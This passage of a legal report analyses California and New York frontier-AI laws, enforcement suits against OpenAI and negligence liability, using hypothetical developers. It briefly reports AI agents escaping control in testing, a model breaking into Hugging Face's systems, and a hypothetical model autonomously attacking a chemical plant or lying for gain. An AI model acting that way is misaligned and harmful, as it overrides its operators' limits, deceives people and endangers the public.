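The older law also offers more remedies. Bonta wants injunctions, the surrender of profits and the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired unfairly, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. But its civil penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 episodes counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if the court based the number of violations on the number of people misled, as California courts have sometimes done in consumer cases.

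The two claims treat fault differently. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can find a statement fraudulent because it was likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it. In the nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A court would have to weigh that harm against that value, much as in Learned Hand's formula, and would judge OpenAI's testing by a standard that OpenAI did not write. The word "knowingly" may help the state with this claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger.

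No court has ruled on the allegations. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. This dispute would have been less likely under SB 1047, which expressly entitled the attorney general to the unredacted protocol and audit report.

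Private groups have sued too. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, seeking an injunction but no money. Only the attorney general can recover SB 53's penalties, but private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge business practices that violate other statutes if they first show that they lost money or property themselves. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court allowed an organisation to meet this test by showing that it had diverted staff time to respond to the practice it was challenging. The non-profits may be able to do the same, although the companies will probably argue that campaigning about AI is what such groups exist to do.

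### Weakening a promise lawfully

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing the risks of more capable models. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

SB 53 allows a developer to weaken a promise in its framework if it publishes the change with a justification, which may simply be competition. Once the change takes effect, the attorney general can enforce only the weaker promise. Anthropic may not have needed this procedure, because it had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. The act does not make binding a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy, though a company that misled people about such a promise might still break the rule on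 false statements.

KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found in its latest safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds. Under SB 1047, each company would have looked better in court because its rivals had retreated too, but the court could still have found all four careless. Courts have no opportunity to make that finding under SB 53. Disclosure still lets outsiders see the retreat and complain about it. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework.

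### Independent verification and auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on outside checks on AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The governor's announcement, reproduced in Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), describes the laws this way. Neither law seems to require frontier developers to hire a verifier or auditor, since Newsom's advisers proposed making independent testing mandatory two months later.

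An auditor assessing compliance with SB 53 would have to pass Alder, the company with the weak framework, if it followed its plan to discuss chemical weapons for an afternoon. An organisation assessing the model's safety could conclude that the plan was inadequate and the model dangerous. But Alder could still sell the model unless its framework or another law required a good assessment before release.

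Under early drafts of SB 813, if someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a verified model had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff would have had to prove otherwise. The governor's one-sentence description of the signed law doesn't mention this presumption, but a description that short is weak evidence of what the statute contains. Without the presumption, a developer could still offer a favourable assessment as evidence, and the jury would decide how much weight to give it.

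A presumption would matter most when the victim has little information about what the developer did. Suppose Birch has its model verified in March and removes a monitoring system in May, and a criminal uses the model in June. To overcome the presumption, the victim would have to find out what Birch had changed, and the best evidence would be inside the company. A well-drafted rule would limit the protection to the version the organisation examined, and withdraw it if the developer had concealed something important.

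Any legal benefit would also make the independence of the verifiers more important. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been, which a court would need to know to decide whether the company had been negligent.

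Illinois's SB 315, one of the three state laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, requires outside audits. According to Arnold and Llerena, it defines critical safety incidents exactly as California's law does. An auditor in Illinois might therefore learn of a break-in that the developer does not have to report.

### Newsom's November proposals

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, publicly asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including ways to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that some of the ideas he wanted them to study had been in SB 1047, which he vetoed two years earlier.

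The recommendations, which he released on 18 November, would change the basis of SB 53. The state would set baseline standards for safety and security, so Alder could no longer comply just by following its own weak plan. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and could limit the use of AI to design more advanced AI. The advisers also want the state to license verification organisations and to consider assigning them to companies, which would reduce the pressure that Saurous described. Whistleblower protection would extend to former employees and to contractors, whom the legislature dropped from SB 53 in 2025.

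A baseline standard could apply with or without fault. If the state required eight weeks of expert testing for chemical weapons, a developer that stopped after seven would break the rule even if it had good reasons. If the state required "adequate" testing, a court would again have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, with expert witnesses on both sides. A fixed requirement is easier to enforce but goes out of date faster, which was Anthropic's main complaint about prescriptive rules in 2024. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, but Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them.

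### The federal threat to state laws

CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to block state AI safety laws. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money.

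An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law when Congress passes a statute that expressly displaces it, conflicts with it or leaves no room for it. A federal agency can also preempt state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given it the authority. Congress still has not passed a comprehensive AI statute, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. California Attorney General Bonta counts three federal attempts to stop the states from regulating AI, all of which he opposed (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

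Without a federal statute, the Justice Department or a developer would have to rely mainly on the Constitution to challenge the laws. Either could argue that California and New York burden interstate commerce by regulating models that companies sell across the country. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pig farming in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 does not favour Californian companies over out-of-state ones, and many of the companies it regulates are Californian.

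The First Amendment is a more serious problem for a law based on disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could object that SB 53 similarly forces it to publish its views on catastrophic risk, which experts dispute. California would reply that the framework describes a company's own safety procedures, much as a manufacturer's warning describes its product, and that governments may require businesses to disclose such facts. The state's argument seems stronger for a list of tests and security measures than for a company's opinion on how dangerous its models might become.

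SB 1047's duty of care would have been less vulnerable to this challenge because it mainly regulated conduct. Relying on disclosure made SB 53 easier to pass but may have made it easier to attack in court. If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the duty to follow the published framework would also lose most of its effect.

Congress could remove the uncertainty by passing a federal law. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still thinks AI is better regulated at the federal level. Bonta opposes preemption, but he joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models immediately. Under SB 53, the emergency office may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer can then comply with that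 rule instead. The accord that six technology executives signed with Trump on 29 September is voluntary, so it would not qualify and does not preempt state law.

The effect of a federal statute would depend on its exceptions. If Congress preempted only state laws written specifically for AI models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be unenforceable, but Bonta could continue his suit because nuisance and unfair competition law apply to every business. If Congress prohibited any state claim about how a company trains or tests a model, his suit would probably be preempted too, and injured people might lose their ordinary negligence claims.

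## What ordinary negligence law still requires of developers

Developers were already liable for carelessness before SB 53, and the act leaves that liability in place. When Newsom signed it, Fortune (2025) reported that Wiener had presented it as a law about transparency rather than liability. Section 5(c), in AGORA's copy of the text, makes the act's duties "cumulative" with those under other law and provides that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Section 1424 of the final RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has almost the same wording.

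Private lawsuits can therefore still hold developers to the duty of reasonable care that the legislatures left out of these statutes. A developer cannot defend against a negligence claim by arguing that the legislature replaced its duty of care with a duty to publish. Negligence law also applies to companies too small to need a framework, and it covers single injuries as well as catastrophes. Section 1427(2) of the RAISE Act creates no private right to sue over violations of the act, but a negligence claim rests on the older duty of reasonable care.

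Legislators can protect companies that follow a safety scheme from lawsuits. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence to most suits over injury or property damage, according to the law firm Pillsbury. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such defence, so complying with them gives a developer only some evidence of care.

### Does a developer owe care to strangers?

Suppose Alder spent an afternoon discussing chemical weapons before releasing its model, and has followed its own framework fully. A man with no training uses the model to make a nerve agent and poisons commuters at a station. One commuter, who has never used Alder's products, survives with damaged lungs and sues.

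The commuter must first show that Alder owed her a duty of care. In California everyone has a general duty to use ordinary care, but a company usually has no duty to protect people from someone else's crime unless it has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, or helped to create the danger. The state's Supreme Court restated this rule in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). The commuter would argue that Alder created the danger by releasing the model, and could cite *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road and killed him, and the court held that the station owed that driver a duty. Alder would reply that the station encouraged its listeners to hurry, whereas Alder forbids its customers to make weapons.

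New York's courts would probably be harder to persuade. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the state's highest court held that gun makers had no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns to use care in marketing and distributing their guns. It reasoned that foreseeable harm alone does not create a duty, and that the makers were too remote from the criminals. Alder is less remote if it sells access through its own servers, because it can monitor the poisoner's prompts and close his account. If he downloaded published weights, Alder looks much more like a gun maker. Under *Hamilton*, a developer might therefore owe strangers less if it gives up control of its model, even though misuse is then harder to stop.

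Ramakrishnan points out that courts often refuse to impose a duty on ordinary commerce. Car dealers, for example, need not check whether their customers have driving licences. But he rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse. A court could instead recognise a duty only for the gravest kinds of misuse, such as weapons, which developers already say they guard against.

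A pending case in San Francisco may test whether developers owe a duty to people who never used the product. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2025, a dead woman's estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's delusions about her before he killed her. The suits that Ramakrishnan lists include seven others filed against OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025.

Courts have issued few rulings on AI developers' negligence so far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, including negligence. The parties agreed to settle that case and four related ones in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The decision does not bind courts in California or New York, and it concerned harm to a user rather than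 to a third party.

### Proving that the developer was careless

If Alder owed the commuter a duty, she would have to prove that Alder failed to use reasonable care. Alder's compliance with its own framework would not be enough to defeat her claim, because a company cannot lower the legal standard by adopting a weak framework. Her lawyers would compare Alder's afternoon of discussion with what other developers do, and the frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 requires would make that comparison easier.

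RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey 2024) advises developers that skipping the industry's leading safety practices increases their exposure to liability. But following industry custom does not guarantee safety from a lawsuit. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, and Hand concluded that the whole trade might have been too slow to adopt them. A jury could similarly decide that every frontier developer tests too little.

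Birch, the company with the demanding framework, broke SB 53 by skipping a promised week of testing and a second outside approval. In a negligence case, it could still argue that its testing exceeded what reasonable care required. New York's highest court held in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking an internal rule is no basis for liability if the rule demands more than ordinary care. California courts let juries consider a company's internal rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard. Birch could therefore win a negligence case and Alder could lose one, even though only Alder obeyed SB 53.

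The commuter would still need to explain to a jury what Alder should have done. Long-standing efforts to define "reasonable" software development have produced little agreement, according to an essay in Lawfare. Ramakrishnan adds that many of the experts who could testify used to work for the leading laboratories, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. The new statutes help a little. A plaintiff could ask the court to order Alder to hand over the unredacted documents that SB 53 makes it keep. The California State Senate describes verification under SB 813 as voluntary, but a developer that declined it might also have to explain why.

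### Causation and the kinds of loss that count

The commuter must also show that Alder's carelessness caused her injury. Poor testing is not enough if better tests would also have missed the danger. Alder might also argue that the poisoner would have used a rival's model instead, and the parties would then dispute what information he could have got from it.

In both states, a criminal's involvement does not normally break the causal link if his conduct was foreseeable. If the link is unbroken, a California court could make Alder pay all of the commuter's medical bills and lost wages, even though the poisoner was mostly to blame. Alder would owe only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

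A model can cause harm without a human criminal being involved. In such a case, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code prevents a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer may still argue that it took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen what the model did.

The hardest part for a victim is often discovering that a model was involved at all. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model.

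Damaged lungs count as harm in a negligence case, but lost money alone often does not. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected local businesses' claims for income lost after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. New York's highest court had reached a similar result in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001), where a building's partial collapse closed nearby shops. A café that loses a month's trade because police seal off the poisoned station would probably recover nothing from Alder.

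This rule leaves a serious gap when models commit fraud. Ramakrishnan describes a sales agent that malfunctions and cheats a customer because its developer was careless. Under the traditional rule, the developer owes the customer no duty because the loss is purely financial and the two have no special relationship. Bank account holders might likewise have no negligence claim against a developer whose model stole $1 billion from them, even though the theft would be a catastrophe as defined by SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both count the loss of intangible property.

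Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty of care against releasing models whose conduct would be fraud or another serious wrong if a human did it. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let the victim of an employee's fraud sue the employer for careless supervision because the employer allegedly knew, or should have known, that the employee was a risk. A developer whose tests had shown its model lying for gain would be in a similar position, although a court would have to accept the comparison between a model and an employee.

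A company in Hugging Face's position might struggle for the same reason. If a model breaks into the company's systems but damages nothing, the company's main loss is the cost of finding out what happened. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected a trespass claim over thousands of unwanted emails because they had not damaged Intel's computers or stopped them working. The claim would be stronger if the model corrupted files or disabled servers, but courts have not settled when harm to data counts as property damage.

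### Using a breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act

A plaintiff can sometimes avoid arguing about reasonable care by showing that the defendant broke a safety statute. Lawyers call this negligence per se. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes carelessness if four conditions hold:

- the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
- the violation caused death or injury to a person or property;
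- the injury resulted from the kind of event the legislature meant to prevent;
- the victim belonged to the group the legislature meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. New York's rule for statutes is stricter. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), its highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself. But breaking an agency's regulation, such as one that DIGIT might adopt, is only some evidence of negligence there.

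The requirement that the injury match the statute's purpose is a problem for disclosure laws. The classic illustration is the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), in which a shipowner ignored a rule requiring pens for animals on board and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep into the sea. Pens would have saved them, but the claim failed because the rule's purpose was to stop disease from spreading.

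| Duty the developer broke | Could the commuter use it? |
|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Probably not, because publication would rarely have stopped the attack |
| Making no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Probably not, unless someone relied on the statement in a way that led to her injury |
| Reporting a past incident to the state | Only if officials would have acted on the report in time |
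| Following its own framework | Arguably, if the step it skipped would have prevented the attack |
| Warning an authority of imminent danger within 24 hours | Yes, if a prompt warning would have prevented the attack |

The duty to warn fits best. Suppose the poisoner had already injured people at another station, and on Monday morning Alder found chat logs showing that he planned a second attack. Both acts would require Alder to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, by Tuesday morning. If it told nobody and the second attack injured the commuter on Wednesday, her injury would be the harm the legislators wanted the warning to prevent.

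The duty to follow a framework is more doubtful. The commuter could argue that a framework exists to reduce catastrophic risks and that one of those risks harmed her. Alder could reply that the California act is, by its title, a transparency act, and that legislators treated "due care" as a separate matter on which safety would depend "in part". It could add that courts adopt a statute as the standard of care because legislators chose the precaution, whereas here the company chose it. Both sides have a reasonable case. If the commuter won this argument, developers would have another reason to promise as little as possible in their frameworks.

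In New York, Alder would also argue that using the act in this way creates the private right of action that section 1427(2) withholds. The commuter could answer that she is using the act only to prove a breach of an existing duty, which section 1424 preserves. Even if she lost on negligence per se, she could still try to prove carelessness with ordinary evidence.

### Other laws that plaintiffs could use

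A breach of SB 53 could probably support a private suit under California's Unfair Competition Law, even though only the attorney general can seek the act's own penalties. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed such a suit based on a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under that statute. In a suit over SB 53, a court could order Alder to follow its framework but could not award damages for the commuter's hospital bills.

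Only the attorney general can sue under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, but she can seek restitution and damages as well as an injunction. The section requires repeated fraud or illegality, which includes conduct affecting more than one person, so one misleading announcement to thousands of customers could be enough. A developer that repeatedly broke its own framework would also be at risk, but ordinary carelessness probably does not count as illegality.

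Consumers who lose money through deceptive business practices can sue under section 349 of New York's General Business Law. An amendment signed in December 2025 also lets the attorney general, but not private plaintiffs, challenge "unfair" practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. This test resembles Learned Hand's formula, and it may be the closest thing the attorney general now has to a general standard of care for AI developers.

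Plaintiffs may also argue for strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that frontier AI development is abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and that developers should pay for the harm even when they were careful. Courts seldom add to the activities they treat as abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would discourage useful products, and gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that one of its students becomes a successful hacker. Some courts may instead treat models as products, for which manufacturers face stricter rules in some circumstances, but Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

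### Can lawsuits replace a statutory duty?

One argument for leaving the standard of care to the courts is that negligence law is broad. It covers careless internal testing and poor protection of model weights as well as public releases. A jury can consider precautions invented after the statutes passed, and damages have no $1 million limit. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that companies may find it harder to influence judges in many states than a single regulator. On this view, courts set the standard of care, using information they lacked before SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

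This argument is strongest when a model physically injures people and no criminal is involved, because duty and damage are fairly easy to establish. It is much weaker for weapons attacks, where courts in the two states may disagree about duty, and weakest for theft and fraud, where there may be no claim. SB 1047 included rules for all three situations.

Lawsuits are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a case can take several years or even decades to go from filing to final judgment, and that most viable claims settle first, as *Garcia* did. Settlements compensate victims but give later developers little guidance. Companies must decide what to test long before a court rules on which tests they should have run. The companies most willing to release a model may also be those that have most underestimated its risks.

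A very large claim could even make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan imagines a company that has caused more harm than it can pay for. While the case is pending, its managers may gamble on a risky new model, because success could save the company and failure would cost its owners little more than they already expect to lose.

Ramakrishnan has changed his mind about how far society can rely on tort law. In September 2024, five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were emerging, and that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, with independent parties checking their work. There is little evidence on which legal measures would work best, and Romanosky, Treyger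 and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* because of that uncertainty.

Legislators could improve negligence law without replacing it. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer injures someone after failing to hire independent investigators, and personal liability for its directors if the harm is catastrophic. These rules would give companies a financial reason to look for dangers. He doubts they would be enough, because the largest harms would still bankrupt the company that caused them.

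## The same release judged under each of the four texts

Suppose a company called Cedar earns $10 billion a year and spends $1 billion on the computing power to train a model, using far more than 10^26 operations. Assume also that each text is in force and that Cedar sells the model in both states. All four texts would then apply to Cedar.

Cedar's conduct varies across five versions of the case. In the first three, a customer leaves the model running unattended, and it breaks into a chemical plant's control system on its own initiative. The break-in causes an explosion that kills 60 people and destroys $1.2 billion of property.

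1. Undetected flaw: Cedar tests the model as thoroughly as anyone knows how and finds nothing. No method available at launch would have revealed the danger.
2. Careless release: Cedar runs a few quick tests. Its rivals all use a longer test that would have exposed the danger.
3. Knowing release: Cedar's testers watch the model attack simulated plants in 4 of 50 trials. The executives read the results and release it anyway, which Cedar's framework allows.
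4. Broken promise: Cedar's framework promises two weeks of attacks by outside testers before release, but Cedar stops after one. The model turns out to be safe.
5. Careless statement: Cedar's chief executive says in an interview that the model can't break into industrial systems. He believes it, but he is relying on tests of an older and weaker model. The claim is false, though no harm follows.

"Framework" here includes the safety and security protocol that the two earlier texts required. In each case, unless otherwise noted, Cedar follows its framework, publishes accurate documents and reports the explosion on time.

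The explosion is serious enough for every text, but only just for the first RAISE Act. Sixty deaths fall short of that act's threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, so the explosion counts only because the property loss exceeds $1 billion. If the plant had been worth $900 million, at least 40 more people would have had to be killed or seriously injured. (New York could still have argued that the release risked a larger disaster than the one that happened, since the ban concerned risk.)

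In every case, only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The amounts below are the most a court could impose for a first violation.

| What Cedar did | SB 1047 (California sues) | First RAISE Act (New York sues) | SB 53 (California sues) | Final RAISE Act (New York sues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Undetected flaw, 60 deaths | Unclear. Cedar met the care duties but broke the ban if the ban requires no fault. $100 million if so | Unclear. Cedar broke the ban if the ban requires no fault. $10 million if so | No violation | No violation |
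| 2. Careless release, 60 deaths | Violation. Negligence. $100 million | Probable violation. Negligence at most. $10 million | No violation | Unclear. No violation unless the framework lacks detail. No state of mind specified. $1 million if so |
| 3. Knowing release, 60 deaths | Violation. Negligence is enough. $100 million | Violation. Negligence at most. $10 million | The release is lawful. $1 million for a misleading statement (unreasonable or in bad faith) or a missing report (no state of mind specified) | The same as SB 53 |
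| 4. Broken promise, no harm | Violation. No state of mind specified. No penalty without an imminent threat | Unclear whether "implement" means "follow". No state of mind specified. $10 million if it does | Violation. No state of mind specified. $1 million | Violation. No state of mind specified. $1 million |
| 5. Careless statement, no harm | No violation, unless it related to the protocol and broke another state law. No penalty | No violation, because the state must prove knowledge | Violation. Unreasonableness is enough. $1 million | Violation. Unreasonableness is enough. $1 million |

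Cedar earns $100 million in under four days, $10 million in about nine hours and $1 million in 53 minutes. Under SB 1047 the attorney general could also have sought damages, which would have mattered far more to Cedar than the penalty because $1.2 billion of property was destroyed. The other three texts don't provide for damages, but victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims.

### Undetected, careless and knowing releases

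Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, Cedar's liability for the explosion depends largely on what it knew or should have known. If nobody could have found the flaw, Cedar is liable only if a court considers the actual risk rather than how the risk looked at launch. California would have had a somewhat better chance than New York of persuading a court to do that, because of SB 1047's drafting history and its requirement that courts construe it liberally.

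The careless release is an easier case for both states. Under SB 1047, courts were to compare a developer's protocol with those of its rivals, and Cedar's would have looked inferior. California would also have had to show that the violation caused the deaths, which it could do here because the rivals' test would have exposed the danger. If that test would also have missed the danger, Cedar could have argued that its carelessness made no difference and that it owed no penalty.

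Under the first RAISE Act, New York would not have had to prove causation. But the act's requirement of appropriate safeguards and its ban on unreasonable risk did not mention the quality of testing, so the attorney general would have had to argue that a company cannot choose appropriate safeguards against a danger it has barely looked for. That argument would probably have succeeded, because any competent developer would have seen the risk before launch.

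None of the four texts sets a higher maximum penalty for a knowing release than for a careless one. Whether the release was knowing or careless would affect how much of the maximum a court imposed. Under SB 1047, a knowing release could also have led to punitive damages, since the executives themselves approved it.

All three releases are lawful under SB 53. Gluck observes that neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act explicitly requires any specific test, which leaves open how much testing a developer must do. Cedar's framework probably complies in California even though it provides only for quick tests, but this is less certain in New York, which requires detail.

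Cedar must report the explosion in all three cases. Where the flaw was undetectable, it might argue that the risk was not "foreseeable" and so not a catastrophic risk as the acts define it. It would still have to report, because both enacted laws separately list a loss of control that causes death as a reportable incident, whether or not it was foreseeable.

### What SB 53 punishes in a knowing release

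Suppose Cedar's framework says that the executive committee will consider all risk assessments before each release. If the committee considers the 4 attacks in 50 trials, notes that a rival is launching on Thursday, and votes to go ahead, it has met this requirement.

Cedar must still publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. Section 22757.12(c)(2), in AGORA's copy of SB 53, requires a large developer to summarize in that report the risk assessments it conducted under its framework and their results. If Cedar reports the 4 attacks accurately, it may sell the model. If it leaves them out, the report doesn't comply and Cedar faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If it writes that testing found no significant danger, it has also made a misleading statement, and it can't claim good faith because the executives had read the results.

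This rule is better than it looks in the table, because a company that has to publish a danger may decide to fix it first. Few boards would want to launch a product alongside a statement that it attacked chemical plants in 8% of trials. Customers would ask about the statement, and after an accident victims' lawyers would quote it.

But Cedar could weaken the disclosure in several ways. The duty covers only assessments conducted under the framework, so Cedar could argue that an engineer's experiment was informal research. It could summarise the result as "unexpected network activity in a minority of runs", and the state would have to prove that this was materially misleading. It could also redact details to protect public safety or its own cybersecurity, though it would have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allowed.

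SB 53 would protect a worried employee whose job covers these risks if she sent the test results to California's attorney general before launch. But SB 53 has no rule against the release itself, so the attorney general would need another law, such as public nuisance, to stop it.

After the explosion, Cedar has 15 days to report it to California and 72 hours to report it to New York. If Cedar had omitted the trials from its transparency report, made a false statement about them and failed to report the explosion, California could seek up to $3 million for the three violations, or 0.25% of the value of the property destroyed. Cedar could avoid these penalties by disclosing the trials accurately and reporting the explosion on time.

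New York's legislature could have removed the ban and still kept knowing releases unlawful by retaining the first act's duty to implement appropriate safeguards. Under that duty alone, New York could have sued over the knowing release, and probably over the careless one, because Cedar put nothing in place to stop attacks that its tests had shown or should have shown. DLA Piper (2025) understood that Hochul and the legislators had agreed to remove the ban, but could not tell whether the duty would remain. The final act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), contains neither the ban nor the duty.

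### A broken promise that harms nobody

The enacted laws are tougher than SB 1047 on Cedar for ending its outside testing a week early. SB 1047 required a developer to ensure that its staff implemented the protocol as written, so Cedar would have violated it whatever the reason for stopping. The attorney general could have asked a court to order the missing week of tests and to make Cedar pay the state's legal costs, but Cedar would have faced no penalty because the violation hurt nobody.

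The one exception was a violation that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Courts usually read an adjective placed before two nouns as applying to both, so the threat would probably have had to be imminent too. The state could have argued that "imminent" describes only the risk, and that a more distant threat would also justify a penalty. Even then, it would have struggled to call a missing week of tests a threat once the model had proved safe.

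Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, Cedar can owe up to $1 million for the same conduct. Whether this deters Cedar more than SB 1047's larger penalty depends on how often the state catches harmless breaches. Suppose 1 in 1,000 such breaches leads to harm, and the state always discovers those. Cedar's expected penalty under SB 1047 is then at most $100,000 (one thousandth of $100 million). The expected penalty under SB 53 is about $200,000 if California also discovers 1 in 5 of the harmless breaches, which deters more than SB 1047, but only about $50,000 if it discovers 1 in 20, which deters less.

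For a company like Cedar, the $1 million penalty is the stronger deterrent only if the chance of getting caught is more than 100 times the chance of causing harm. That is quite possible for rare disasters, but only if the state can detect skipped tests, and SB 53 requires no audits.

The result under the first RAISE Act is unclear. A developer had to "implement" its protocol before deployment, but the text printed by the New York State Senate contains no separate duty to comply with it. Cedar could argue that a company implements a plan by adopting it and assigning people to carry it out. The attorney general could answer that running a two-week test for only one week does not implement it. The attorney general's reading is more natural, and it would have exposed Cedar to a penalty of up to $10 million even if no harm resulted.

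Even under SB 53, it can be hard to tell whether a developer has broken a promise. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's defence depended on its claim that the model could not work on its own for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability and based its conclusion on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the ability, since an earlier and less advanced model already led the world on benchmarks for autonomous work.

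Suppose Cedar's framework promises extra safeguards "if the model can work autonomously for a day". Cedar's tests wrongly suggest that it can't, so Cedar leaves the safeguards out. If a court looks at what the model could really do, Cedar has broken its framework without being at fault. If the court looks at what Cedar concluded, Cedar has complied, however poor the tests were. The earlier texts raise much the same problem over "unreasonable risk", but Cedar can solve this one in its own favour by writing "if our tests show that the model can work autonomously for a day".

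### A careless statement that harms nobody

The chief executive's mistaken claim in the interview would have had no consequences under either earlier text. It would not have broken the first RAISE Act's rule, because he did not know it was false and it was not about a document that the act required.

SB 1047 had an even narrower rule. Section 22607(a)(3) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) prohibited false or materially misleading statements only if they related to the protocol and also violated another state law. The rule appears among the whistleblower protections, so the drafters may have been thinking mainly of what companies told their employees. The chief executive described the model's abilities and did not mention the protocol. If he had, California might have used its Unfair Competition Law to show the required violation of another state law. Even then,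 SB 1047 set no penalty for a statement that caused no harm.

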